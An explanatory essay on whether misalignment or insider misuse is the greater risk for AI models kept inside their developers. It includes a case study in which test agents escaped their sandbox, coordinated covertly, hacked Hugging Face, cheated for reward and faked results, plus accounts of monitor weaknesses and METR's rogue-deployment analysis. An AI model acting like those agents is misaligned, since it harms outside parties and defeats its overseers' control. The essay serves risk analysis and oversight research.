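# AI research models used only inside their developer: is misuse or misalignment the greater risk?

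## What is an internal-only research model, and how does its use differ from a public product's?

Leading AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, use new models for their own coding and research weeks or months before customers can use them, and they never sell some models at all. A strong model carries at least two risks. One is misuse, where someone deliberately uses the model to cause harm. The other is misalignment, where the model pursues aims or takes actions that its developer and users did not intend and would reject. A company that sells access to the general public has to expect misuse. Keeping a model internal excludes most of the strangers who might misuse it, which raises the question of whether misalignment is then the greater risk.

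Developers' safety policies have mostly focused on testing models shortly before launch. METR, a non-profit evaluator, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that this approach suits products like cars and toys, where the buyer runs most of the risk, but suits powerful AI models poorly because they can harm the public before they are released. A thief may copy the model, an employee may use it for private ends, or AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision) may sabotage the company's own research. Testing just before launch does little to address these risks.

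### Terms

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Taken literally, this includes a small in-house spam filter, so the paper focuses only on highly advanced systems with broad abilities.

If internal deployment means that a model is used exclusively inside its developer, a model stops counting once any outside partner can use it, even if the developer's own use is unchanged. Anthropic's staff, for example, rely heavily on Claude Mythos 5, which a small number of outside partners can also use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts any model that does "privileged tasks" for its developer, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining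 core systems, whether or not outsiders can use it. It is simplest to define internal deployment as a developer's use of its own model for its own work, and an internal-only model as one in internal deployment that the developer has not released and does not currently plan to release. An internal-only model is a research model if it can do a substantial share of AI research and engineering.

Training a model produces a set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. The developer adds safeguards by training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. One set of weights can therefore appear in several forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports test results and accompanied the release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, describes the two as configurations of a single model. Fable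 5.1 is open to general users, and its filters block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is available to vetted people and organisations, with some of those filters relaxed. There is also a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards.

Developers have good reason to make helpful-only versions, since a model that declines to discuss virology cannot show how much virology it knows. Anthropic therefore used a helpful-only snapshot of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in a trial measuring how much it helped people with virology protocols. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) mentions the trial and adds that the practice substantially increases the potential for misuse by insiders.

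*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes four kinds of AI risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In misuse, a person directs the model to do harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the model does something harmful that it knows its developer does not want. A mistake is harm that the model causes without realising it, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise when many people, firms and models interact and no single party is at fault.

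The argument over internal-only models is mainly about misuse and misalignment, though the two are not always easy to separate from other risks. Stix and colleagues worry that a company could quietly accumulate power through its models, which looks like misuse if an executive plans it and like a structural risk if nobody does. The line between mistakes and misalignment is also unclear. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, one of a series of public assessments of the company's own models, excludes honest mistakes from its definition of misalignment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thinks the surrounding analysis is too narrow, because much of the damage in recent incidents was incidental to what the model was trying to do. That seems right as a warning about how incidents are counted, since an agent that breaks something while finishing its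 task could be classed as making a mistake or as misaligned.

### How long models stay inside

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its public launch in 2023. Delaney and colleagues believe the period has since shortened, citing GPT-5's three weeks of outside safety testing. They acknowledge in a footnote that OpenAI may have been testing GPT-5 for longer, so the evidence for a general shortening is thin.

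An early version of Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026. Six weeks later, on 7 April, the company announced a release to a small set of cybersecurity partners. It did not plan a general release, citing the model's ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. A comparable model, Claude Fable 5, was available to general users by late June. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same new model. By that reckoning, the public was at most about four months behind Anthropic's staff, and the version it got was heavily filtered.

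### Model 2

Some internal models have no planned public release. In its Risk Report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a system it calls only "Model 2", which it described as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and a noticeable improvement for internal work. It also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, quoted the company as having no current plans for an external release. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions that it routinely trains and evaluates but never means to sell. The Risk Report also mentions a "Model 1", roughly as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic does not expect to use widely even in-house.

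How much stronger Model 2 is depends on the measure. Anthropic keeps its own version of a public index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 leads on that version by only 1.5 points, or about a month of ordinary progress. That lead is well within the noise, since Anthropic's uncertainty range for Mythos 5.1 on the same index runs from 158 to 169.

The gap is much wider on CoBench, an internal Anthropic test relevant to whether a model could replace the company's researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. Anthropic gives the model a technical problem that its engineers have already solved, along with a snapshot of the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages from before the solution. The model has to find the root cause. A second model grades its answer against the cause the engineers identified, which is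 not in the snapshot.

So the score measures diagnosis. It does not cover deciding which experiments are worth running, which is a large part of a senior researcher's work. Anthropic expects a model that could replace its whole research staff to score at least 85%, possibly much more, so a lower score is evidence against full replacement, but a higher one would not establish it. Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, which probably makes that model look weaker relative to the others. In a later run, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, although staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. One possible explanation, according to Anthropic, is that Mythos 5.1 ran shorter investigations. Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but it does not show that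 Model 2 can do a quarter more of a researcher's job.

By autumn, the gap between internal and public models may have widened. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people in and around the companies were debating whether future models should never be released. Mills relied on more than two dozen mostly unnamed sources, who gave no test scores. There is also public evidence, since a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research model from the company to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

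### Internal and public use compared

| | Public product | Internal model |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Anyone with an account, or vetted customers | Staff, some contractors, the company's own AI agents |
| Safeguards | Refusal training and filters | Can be fewer, down to none |
| Permissions | The customer's files and tools | The developer's code and training systems, sometimes model weights |
| Monitoring | Looks chiefly for harmful users | Looks chiefly for misbehaving models |
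| Outside scrutiny | Testers, customers, journalists | The developer's own reports and a few invited evaluators |

The clearest difference is the number of users, though it is also one of the hardest to quantify. Charnock and colleagues ask developers to disclose roughly how many employees can use an internal model and how senior they are. The label "internal" can also cover people outside the company. By Mowshowitz's account of the August report, traffic from a vendor supplying human feedback on model answers was flagged "internal use" for almost a year, so it ran without the filters against biological weapons work. It involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The fault was in the filtering, but it shows that a software setting can determine who counts as internal, and that the setting can be badly wrong.

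The same episode shows how safeguards differ, since the flag alone switched off the biological filters. A company has reasons to loosen safeguards for its staff. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's filters still block some harmless requests, which would be a nuisance to a security engineer working on the company's own systems.

An internal model has more permissions than a public product. A customer's agent can wreck the customer's files, but Delaney and colleagues report that internal models and the employees who use them can often reach training infrastructure, the systems that run safety tests, security controls and model weights. A model with that access could corrupt the data or code from which the company builds its next model, so the damage would outlast the model that caused it. An insider with the same access could do this too.

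Anthropic has described its monitoring of internal use in unusual detail, which Mowshowitz reproduces. One automated monitor reads the output of most internal users' sessions in the most common agent software. Another reads both prompts and output for a quarter of the coding sessions in which the model might take a consequential action. A further stage discards likely false alarms. It cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine alarms. Human researchers then read about 50 sessions a week. The monitoring does not cover some non-coding use.

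What the monitors are designed to detect matters more here than how much they read. They check the model's conduct, including whether it deceives the user, sabotages an assigned task, weakens the company's security or evades observation. If an employee asked for help with something terrible and the model answered competently and honestly, the exchange would not obviously match any of these categories. Anthropic designed the filters on Fable 5.1, by contrast, to guard against bad actors. Each system fits the danger its designers thought more likely, so internal monitoring of this kind is weak evidence that insiders are not misusing a model.

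Outside scrutiny has increased somewhat since the International AI Safety Report of 2025 noted that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". METR's *Frontier Risk Report* describes a pilot, held between 16 February and 16 March 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part to assess misalignment risks from the agents they use internally. A METR researcher also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses. But both exercises took place at the companies' invitation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, had the authority to request an external review of the August report and did not use it.

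Anthropic now reviews a model before staff start using it, and it first tried Model 2 in places with better controls. The review is much shorter than the one before a public launch. It is mostly discussion among senior people and draws largely on tests of earlier snapshots of the model.

### What internal models do now

Mythos 5 and Model 2 do a great deal of Anthropic's coding, agentic work and generation of training data for other models. Claude models also check one another. One reviews proposed changes to the company's code, and another searches training exercises for any that might reward a model for seeking power. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI's research team used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases.

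The share of code that models write has risen fast, though the public figures are patchy. In 2024 Google said models wrote more than a quarter of its new code. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that models would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, seventeen months later, the company said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, which is less than Amodei forecast.

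Anthropic's staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview, but in August the company did not think its research as a whole was moving even twice as fast as it would without AI. The two can differ because faster coding doesn't shorten an experiment that takes a week to run, and somebody has to check the results. Checking matters because, according to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 often states guesses as facts when it could easily check them, exaggerates how complete its work is and ignores key instructions.

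## Why might misalignment become the main risk when a model stays inside the company?

A developer can keep using its strongest model until some risk becomes intolerable, so it matters which risk becomes intolerable first. This matters most during what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the essay *AI for AI safety*, calls the "sweet spot". In this period, AI models can radically improve safety if people manage to get the work out of them, but they cannot disempower humanity given the precautions people have taken. The safety work could include alignment research, testing other models for dangers, or helping rival developers agree to slow down.

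If developers can pause only for a limited time, Carlsmith thinks the best time is when models can do much of the safety research but could not yet take over. He is unsure whether anyone will get to use this period, especially for long, and notes that models this useful could probably also speed up the development of stronger ones. He also thinks people are right to be sceptical of a plan to race ahead and pause just before models become that dangerous.

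Carlsmith defines the end of the period by what the models could do on their own, but misuse could end it sooner. If a model can guide one employee through building a pathogen, the developer may have to stop using it long before it could threaten anyone unaided, which would also stop the safety research it was doing. Misuse would then be the binding risk, meaning the one that first forces the developer to restrict or stop using the model. The two risks also need different preparations, because vetting employees does nothing about a model that sabotages code, and better alignment does little about an employee with a grudge.

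### The argument in steps

For an internal-only model, the case that misalignment binds first goes like this:

1. Few people can reach the model.
2. The company has chosen those people and watches what they do.
3. Misuse exposure (how many people can reach the model, how many of them intend harm, and how much stands in their way) is therefore orders of magnitude lower than for a public product.
4. Misalignment does not depend on outside users, so keeping them out does not remove it.
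5. The wide permissions and weaker safeguards of internal use may even increase it.
6. So misalignment is the first risk to reach the level at which the developer must restrict or stop using the model.

Not everyone who supports the separate steps of this argument accepts its conclusion. METR points out that taking a model off its public interface would remove the risk from malicious outside users, though the model could still be stolen. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a paper on the trade-off between the two risks, argues that the misuse risk an alignment technique adds depends heavily on who can misuse the model.

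The claim that selection and monitoring make insiders safe has weaker support. Anthropic comes close to making this claim in its August Risk Report. It rates the risk that someone deliberately engineers misalignment into a model as low, partly because it doubts that anyone would set out to cause a catastrophe that way. Mowshowitz objects that a person could introduce a flaw for some smaller purpose and cause something much worse.

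Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, seems to rest on a similar assumption. For models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers show that the models would not make users of their products or people who steal the weights significantly more dangerous. The policy considers malicious employees only at a higher threshold, where AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of whole research teams. At that point Anthropic wants controls that would bind even its chief executive. But an internal research model is the kind most likely to approach that threshold, so the policy starts to address misuse by insiders in roughly the cases where the argument would dismiss it.

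Anthropic expects that, in the near term, the risk of sabotage by a misaligned model will come mostly from systems that major AI companies use extensively themselves. Even without outside customers, such a system could tamper with the training of its successors and manipulate the evidence the company uses to judge whether those successors are safe.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on what evaluators could examine at AI companies, treats internal use as a distinct risk partly because the models often have high autonomy and wide access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), a policy memorandum about AI in US government agencies, goes further and argues that privileged access combined with autonomy makes a misaligned model "functionally indistinguishable" from a human insider threat. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because employees differ from one another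 while every copy of a model has the same weights. A bad disposition in one session may therefore appear in thousands, which makes the harm potentially larger and also easier to notice.

The risk from misalignment probably depends more on how much autonomy the company allows than on which filters it removes. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considered two illustrative cases. If models could not reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything closely, it judged serious sabotage very unlikely. If models routinely carried out large technical jobs with very little oversight, as senior employees do, it judged such sabotage "highly plausible", depending on the models' goals and how closely people monitored them.

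The weaker safeguards in step 5, however, raise the risk of misuse at least as much as the risk of misalignment. For example, removing a filter that blocks questions about pathogens mainly helps a person who wants a pathogen, and has little effect on whether a model will corrupt a training run.

Several sources for these premises, including METR and Charnock and colleagues, do not rank the two risks. Stix and colleagues concentrate on loss of control and the unchecked accumulation of power, and leave most other misuse outside their paper's scope. Their emphasis on misaligned models is therefore little evidence of whether insiders pose a risk.

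*Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from mid-2026, comes closest to making the whole argument. It argues that delaying a release reduces misuse in the near term, but that the larger danger of an AI takeover depends on what happens inside the company, because the model that automates AI research determines the goals of later models. However, the post is about when to release models, and does not claim that misalignment will force a company to restrict a model before misuse does. It also concedes that a model needs more capability to take over from inside a company than after a public release. Keeping a model inside therefore gives some protection against both risks, and the argument has to be that it protects much less against misalignment than against misuse.

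### The sum

The disagreement is easier to see with numbers. A simple estimate of misuse multiplies three quantities:

expected misuse successes per year = people with access × yearly share who attempt serious harm × chance that an attempt succeeds

The figures below are invented, and only show how the sum behaves.

| Case | People with access | Share who attempt harm each year | Chance of success | Expected successes a year |
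|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1% | 0.1 |
| Internal model, staff like the public | 2,000 | 1 in 10 million | 20% | 0.00004 |
| Internal model, riskier staff | 2,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 20% | 0.08 |

In this example, the public product has 50,000 times as many users as the internal model, but insiders face weaker safeguards and are 20 times as likely to succeed at misuse. Keeping the model inside the company therefore cuts expected misuse 2,500-fold. Suppose that misalignment has an expected rate of 0.01 a year for harm of the same size, whether or not the company releases the model, and that the developer would tolerate the same amount of either risk. Misuse is then ten times as large a risk as misalignment for the public product, but misalignment is 250 times as large a risk as misuse for the internal model and would reach the developer's limit first.

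The last row changes only the share of staff who attempt harm. At 1 in 5,000 a year, expected misuse is 0.08, eight times the figure for misalignment, so misuse is the main risk. The two are equal when the attempt rate is the misalignment figure divided by the number of people and by their chance of success, which here is 0.01 ÷ (2,000 × 0.2), or 1 in 40,000 a year.

At a company where 2,000 people have access, that break-even rate means one attempt every 20 years. No company could tell from its own history whether its rate was above or below that. If staff attempted harm at exactly the break-even rate, the chance of seeing no attempts in five years would be about 78%. Even at a rate of 1 in 5,000, it would be about 14%, and higher if the company missed some attempts.

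There is some public evidence that people try to misuse models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cases involving its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the news outlet WDBO, the people involved ranged from spyware vendors to state-sponsored propaganda groups, and some unnamed actors wanted help with research that could have led to biological weapons. These cases are only a selection of what Anthropic detected, and they don't show how often employees attempt misuse. The absence of Mythos models from the cases supports the argument only weakly, because far fewer outsiders could use those models.

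Anthropic also multiplies probabilities to estimate the risk of novel biological weapons. By Mowshowitz's account, the August report gives each threat actor a 1–10% chance of making an attempt, each attempt a 1–10% chance of success, and each success a 5–20% chance per decade that someone uses the weapon. The overall estimate is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which corresponds to about ten actors, since the ranges for one actor multiply to between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low, including the chance that a large state would try if it expected to succeed.

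This way of counting fits the example above poorly, because if the people who matter are ten well-resourced organisations, the rate of attempts per ordinary user is a poor guide to the rate among employees. Keeping a model inside shuts such an organisation out unless it recruits an employee, plants one or steals the weights, and so gives it a reason to try. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, call internal systems a prime target for theft, misuse and sabotage by sophisticated actors, including states. Staff might be more honest than the average customer and still be more likely to include someone working for a hostile group. The break-even rate in the example is only 250 times the public rate, which may not be a large margin when an organised group is choosing its targets.

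The misalignment figure is even harder to estimate, because sabotage usually does its damage later. In February Anthropic described the sabotage it worries about as making a later global catastrophe more likely, for instance by half. If such a catastrophe had a 2% chance of happening anyway, sabotage would add one percentage point. If the chance of such sabotage in a given year were 10%, the expected increase in the probability of catastrophe would be 0.001. With that figure, the break-even attempt rate falls to 1 in 400,000.

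The risk from misalignment also falls if the developer makes its model better aligned. *Misalignment or misuse?* gives a reason to think that misuse might rise at the same time, since techniques that let people shape a model's goals and behaviour also help people with bad aims. Misalignment could therefore be a company's main risk this year, and insider misuse could become the main risk once the company has fixed the worst of the misalignment.

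### Three claims that people often merge

"Misalignment is the main risk for internal models" could mean that misalignment makes up a larger share of the total risk, that it is larger in absolute terms than it would be if the company released the model, or that it is the first risk to limit what the company can safely do.

The easiest claim to defend is that misalignment makes up a larger share of the total risk when a model stays inside the company. In the invented example, it accounts for about 9% of the risk from the public product and 99.6% of the risk from the internal model with ordinary staff. The model behaves the same way in both cases, but the risk of misuse is lower in the second.

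It is much less clear whether the risk from misalignment grows in absolute terms. A developer gives a model more permissions than a customer would, which suggests that an hour of internal work is riskier than an hour of customer work. But a developer that releases a model normally keeps using it internally with the same permissions, so those permissions alone can't make an internal-only model more dangerous than a released one. A better reason to expect an increase is that, as Delaney and colleagues note, models that stay inside get little external scrutiny, so a fault could go unnoticed for longer.

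Whether misuse or misalignment limits a developer first depends on how much of each it will tolerate, as well as on the size of each risk. Suppose it accepts an expected rate of 0.02 a year for misalignment but only 0.00003 for misuse. If the actual risks are 0.01 and 0.00004, only misuse exceeds its limit, although it is 250 times smaller. Real tolerances are hard to compare because companies express them in words. Anthropic wants no significant increase in the likelihood that users cause catastrophic harm, and no sabotage that would "irreversibly and substantially" raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. In February it rated the risks from sabotage and from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel weapons as low with substantial uncertainty. These ratings covered released and internal models together, so they don't show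 which risk was larger for internal use alone.

The record so far partly supports the argument. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) stated that the company's scaling policy had until then come into force mainly over human misuse. Anthropic's leading models were public products during that period. By contrast, misuse concerns held back the release of Claude Mythos Preview but not its use by staff. In April, Anthropic rated the model's misalignment risk as very low but higher than for previous models, and expected to need faster progress on countermeasures to keep risks low.

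Anthropic was not slowing development broadly even after it raised that rating in August, according to Axios. The clearest restriction on internal use was the staged introduction of Model 2, a mild case of misalignment concerns limiting how a model is used. This is not strong evidence about the future, since the company could meet the concern by delaying wider use.

### What the argument assumes

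Someone who accepts the argument needs most of the following to be true:

- **Only a few people have access.** If the 50,000 people behind the unfiltered vendor traffic count as insiders, and the other invented figures stay unchanged, the break-even rate drops to 1 in a million. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another failure, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key for calling Anthropic's models. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without blocking biological filters. An outsider's tip alerted Anthropic, which then closed the route the same day.
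- **Insiders rarely attempt serious harm.** This has to be true of executives as well as junior staff. Buck Shlegeris, in *Buck's Shortform*, endorses a commenter's worry about people who are fully authorised to misuse a model, whom no security measure would stop.
- **Insiders who try often fail.** If every attempt succeeded, the break-even rate in the example would be 1 in 200,000. A helpful-only model and an expert user could bring a company closer to that.
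- **The weights stay where they are.** METR notes that stopping all use of a model does not remove the risk of theft, because the risk comes from having the weights at all. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's security for its weights still leaves attacks by nation-states out of scope.
- **Nothing else carries the danger out.** A company could sell a product built on the same weights, or publish a research artifact (a proof, program or list of software flaws, say) that outsiders can use without the model.
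- **The model can do serious harm by itself.** A model that loses track of long tasks, or works only under close review, may be useful to a malicious expert long before it is capable of sabotage. Misuse could then bind first even with very few insiders.
- **The developer would act on either risk.** Mowshowitz expects Anthropic and its rivals to adjust a threshold, or find a way to ignore it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. If a company does this more readily for misalignment than for misuse, the larger risk may never bind at all.

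## What have internal models done that their developers did not intend?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release. This is the best-documented case of an internal-only model harming people outside its developer. Because OpenAI shut the model down afterwards, it is also the clearest example so far of misalignment being the risk that limits a model's use.

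### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back hidden data called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without direct access to the internet, and OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. It ran the models without the filters that stop customers from hacking with them, to find out the most they could do.

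OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the trouble started in May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a software service they shared. OpenAI published a technical report with a fuller chronology on the same day.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another during training; some reached the internet | One team noticed both around the end of the month |
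| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the shared service | Looked into an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Crashed the service with heavy traffic | Rebuilt it with tighter controls and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Went on attacking OpenAI's own systems | Contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, after it announced a break-in |
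| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated an alert, made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day |

OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible nine days after the first commands were run on Hugging Face's servers, and about eight weeks after the agents' notes were first seen. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An alert about the agents' later attack on OpenAI's network led OpenAI to the answer. Without it, Hugging Face might have identified the source first, since its investigation had turned up an OpenAI address.

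The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and took full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. The agents also used leaked passwords to get into four accounts on four other services. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

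OpenAI let two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control, spend six days at its offices examining the agents' behaviour. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

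### Why the agents did it

OpenAI blames the agents' habits of cheating for reward, refusing to give up on tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and taking on goals from one another.

In one training exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a way to access the original, copied it into its answer and received a high score. Rewarding this cheating made similar behaviour more likely. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that agents had searched their surroundings for such shortcuts more and more often during one of the training runs behind the research model.

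The persistence was partly deliberate, since OpenAI had trained the research model to keep going and to work well with other agents. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than any customer's agent can, and the longer they reasoned, the more likely they were to end up on the message board. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken through the intended flaw, which would mean many agents had tasks that no honest method could complete.

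The unauthorised communication seems to have come from legitimate training. OpenAI teaches its models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool, and it believes the habit carried over to settings where the tool was switched off. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat during training, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

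Accounts of why the agents attacked Hugging Face have changed since July. OpenAI (2026) first said that they were looking for the test's solutions. METR found that agents had worked out how to produce correct flags within hours of setting up the board. But the published ExploitGym paper had led them to believe that an automated scorer would check how they got the flags and fail them for cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the flags they already had would have passed without the break-in.

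Many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote in its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and "could be risky", and weighed the solution against those concerns. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. A few refused, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset. Google DeepMind distinguishes misalignment from a mistake by whether the model knows that its developer would object. By that test, much of this behaviour was misalignment.

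At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and at least 96 transcripts contain faked results. The fakes METR found were small and obvious trials. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary for Redwood's blog, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. One of the most severe cases was an agent that attached a misleading description to a malicious change in Hugging Face's code. If the agents meant to fool a scorer rather than a person, that is somewhat reassuring about their motives but much less so about their abilities, because a forged record would mislead either.

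### What OpenAI did about it

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work on the research model's family, but it found and stopped one more copy six days later. It then encrypted the model and barred its researchers from using it.

OpenAI also requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff must pause the activity after one of the most severe alerts unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 27 June, staff had linked an alert to agents using the shared service as a message board and let the test continue.

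Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported a broader restriction in August, but its cause is less clear. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also decided that Astra, an unreleased model, presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, which committed it to pausing development at that risk level. Strong hacking ability is dangerous whether a criminal or the model directs it, so the pause is weaker evidence about misalignment than the shutdown of the research model.

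OpenAI says Astra played no part in the Hugging Face attack. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes another internal model from the same family that gave itself new administrator access to an OpenAI system on 19 July, using material that earlier agents had left behind.

### How far the case supports the argument

This case supports several parts of the argument that misalignment is the greater risk. Only a small number of OpenAI staff could use the research model. This restriction did not protect Hugging Face, because the harm did not require a malicious user. OpenAI had to stop using the model for reasons unrelated to misuse.

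Some of the attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, so the behavior was not limited to unreleased models. One Sol agent copied rows from a private Hugging Face dataset into a public one. Sol agents made up an estimated 5% of the attackers, but METR identified only 122 of them on the message board, compared with 1,074 agents that ran on the research model. If 5% of about 700 attackers ran on Sol, that is 35 of the 122, or 29%, against 62% for the research model. So Sol agents that found the board seem to have joined the attack about half as often. This comparison is rough, since the 5% is an estimate and agents started at different times, but it suggests that the two models differ in degree rather than in kind.

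The missing safeguards may matter more than which model was involved. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate of such attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software that customers get. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It was already using the same technique to monitor much of its staff's coding, but not the tests in which the incident happened.

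OpenAI made these estimates itself, knowing what to look for. If they are even roughly right, the danger came largely from how OpenAI ran the models, and a company can change that without releasing anything. This fits the claim that weaker safeguards make internal use riskier better than it fits the idea that misalignment is hard to reduce when outsiders have no access to the models.

The episode is also a poor guide to whether a model would sabotage its successors, because the agents were trying to pass a test and METR found no sign of a wider plan against OpenAI or anyone else. But it does show that a model can do damage without any larger aim. The shutdown may also have been unusually easy because so few people relied on the model. A company would find it much harder to switch off a model that writes most of its code.

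METR's investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version. The investigators could not run the research model, and they had so much text that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse it, although Sol agents had taken part in the attack. METR says the agents doing the analysis made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about.

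Commenters on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong were harsher. One argued that a report cannot be called independent if OpenAI can redact it and decide whether to invite the investigators again. Another replied that OpenAI had at least asked them back twice when the first batch of data proved too thin. The findings about what agents wrote to one another are probably solid, because they rest on many records. It is less certain that the agents did nothing worse.

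### What METR had found at four companies

Four months earlier, METR had tried to judge how likely such trouble was. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI in-house. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering all four.

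METR asked whether the companies' agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. It used a framework from criminal investigation: means (what harmful things the agents can do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards). METR concluded that the agents of February and March plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the robustness of potential rogue deployments to increase substantially within months.

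The July break-in does not quite match METR's definition, because OpenAI had started the agents itself. It is otherwise close to what METR described, since hundreds of agents did something nobody had permitted and OpenAI did not know for more than a week. But the attack was fragile. Activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, including those of every coordinator METR had identified. On 19 July, agents in a separate test used what earlier agents had left to regain administrator access. This was a step towards robustness, because stopping the original agents would not have prevented it.

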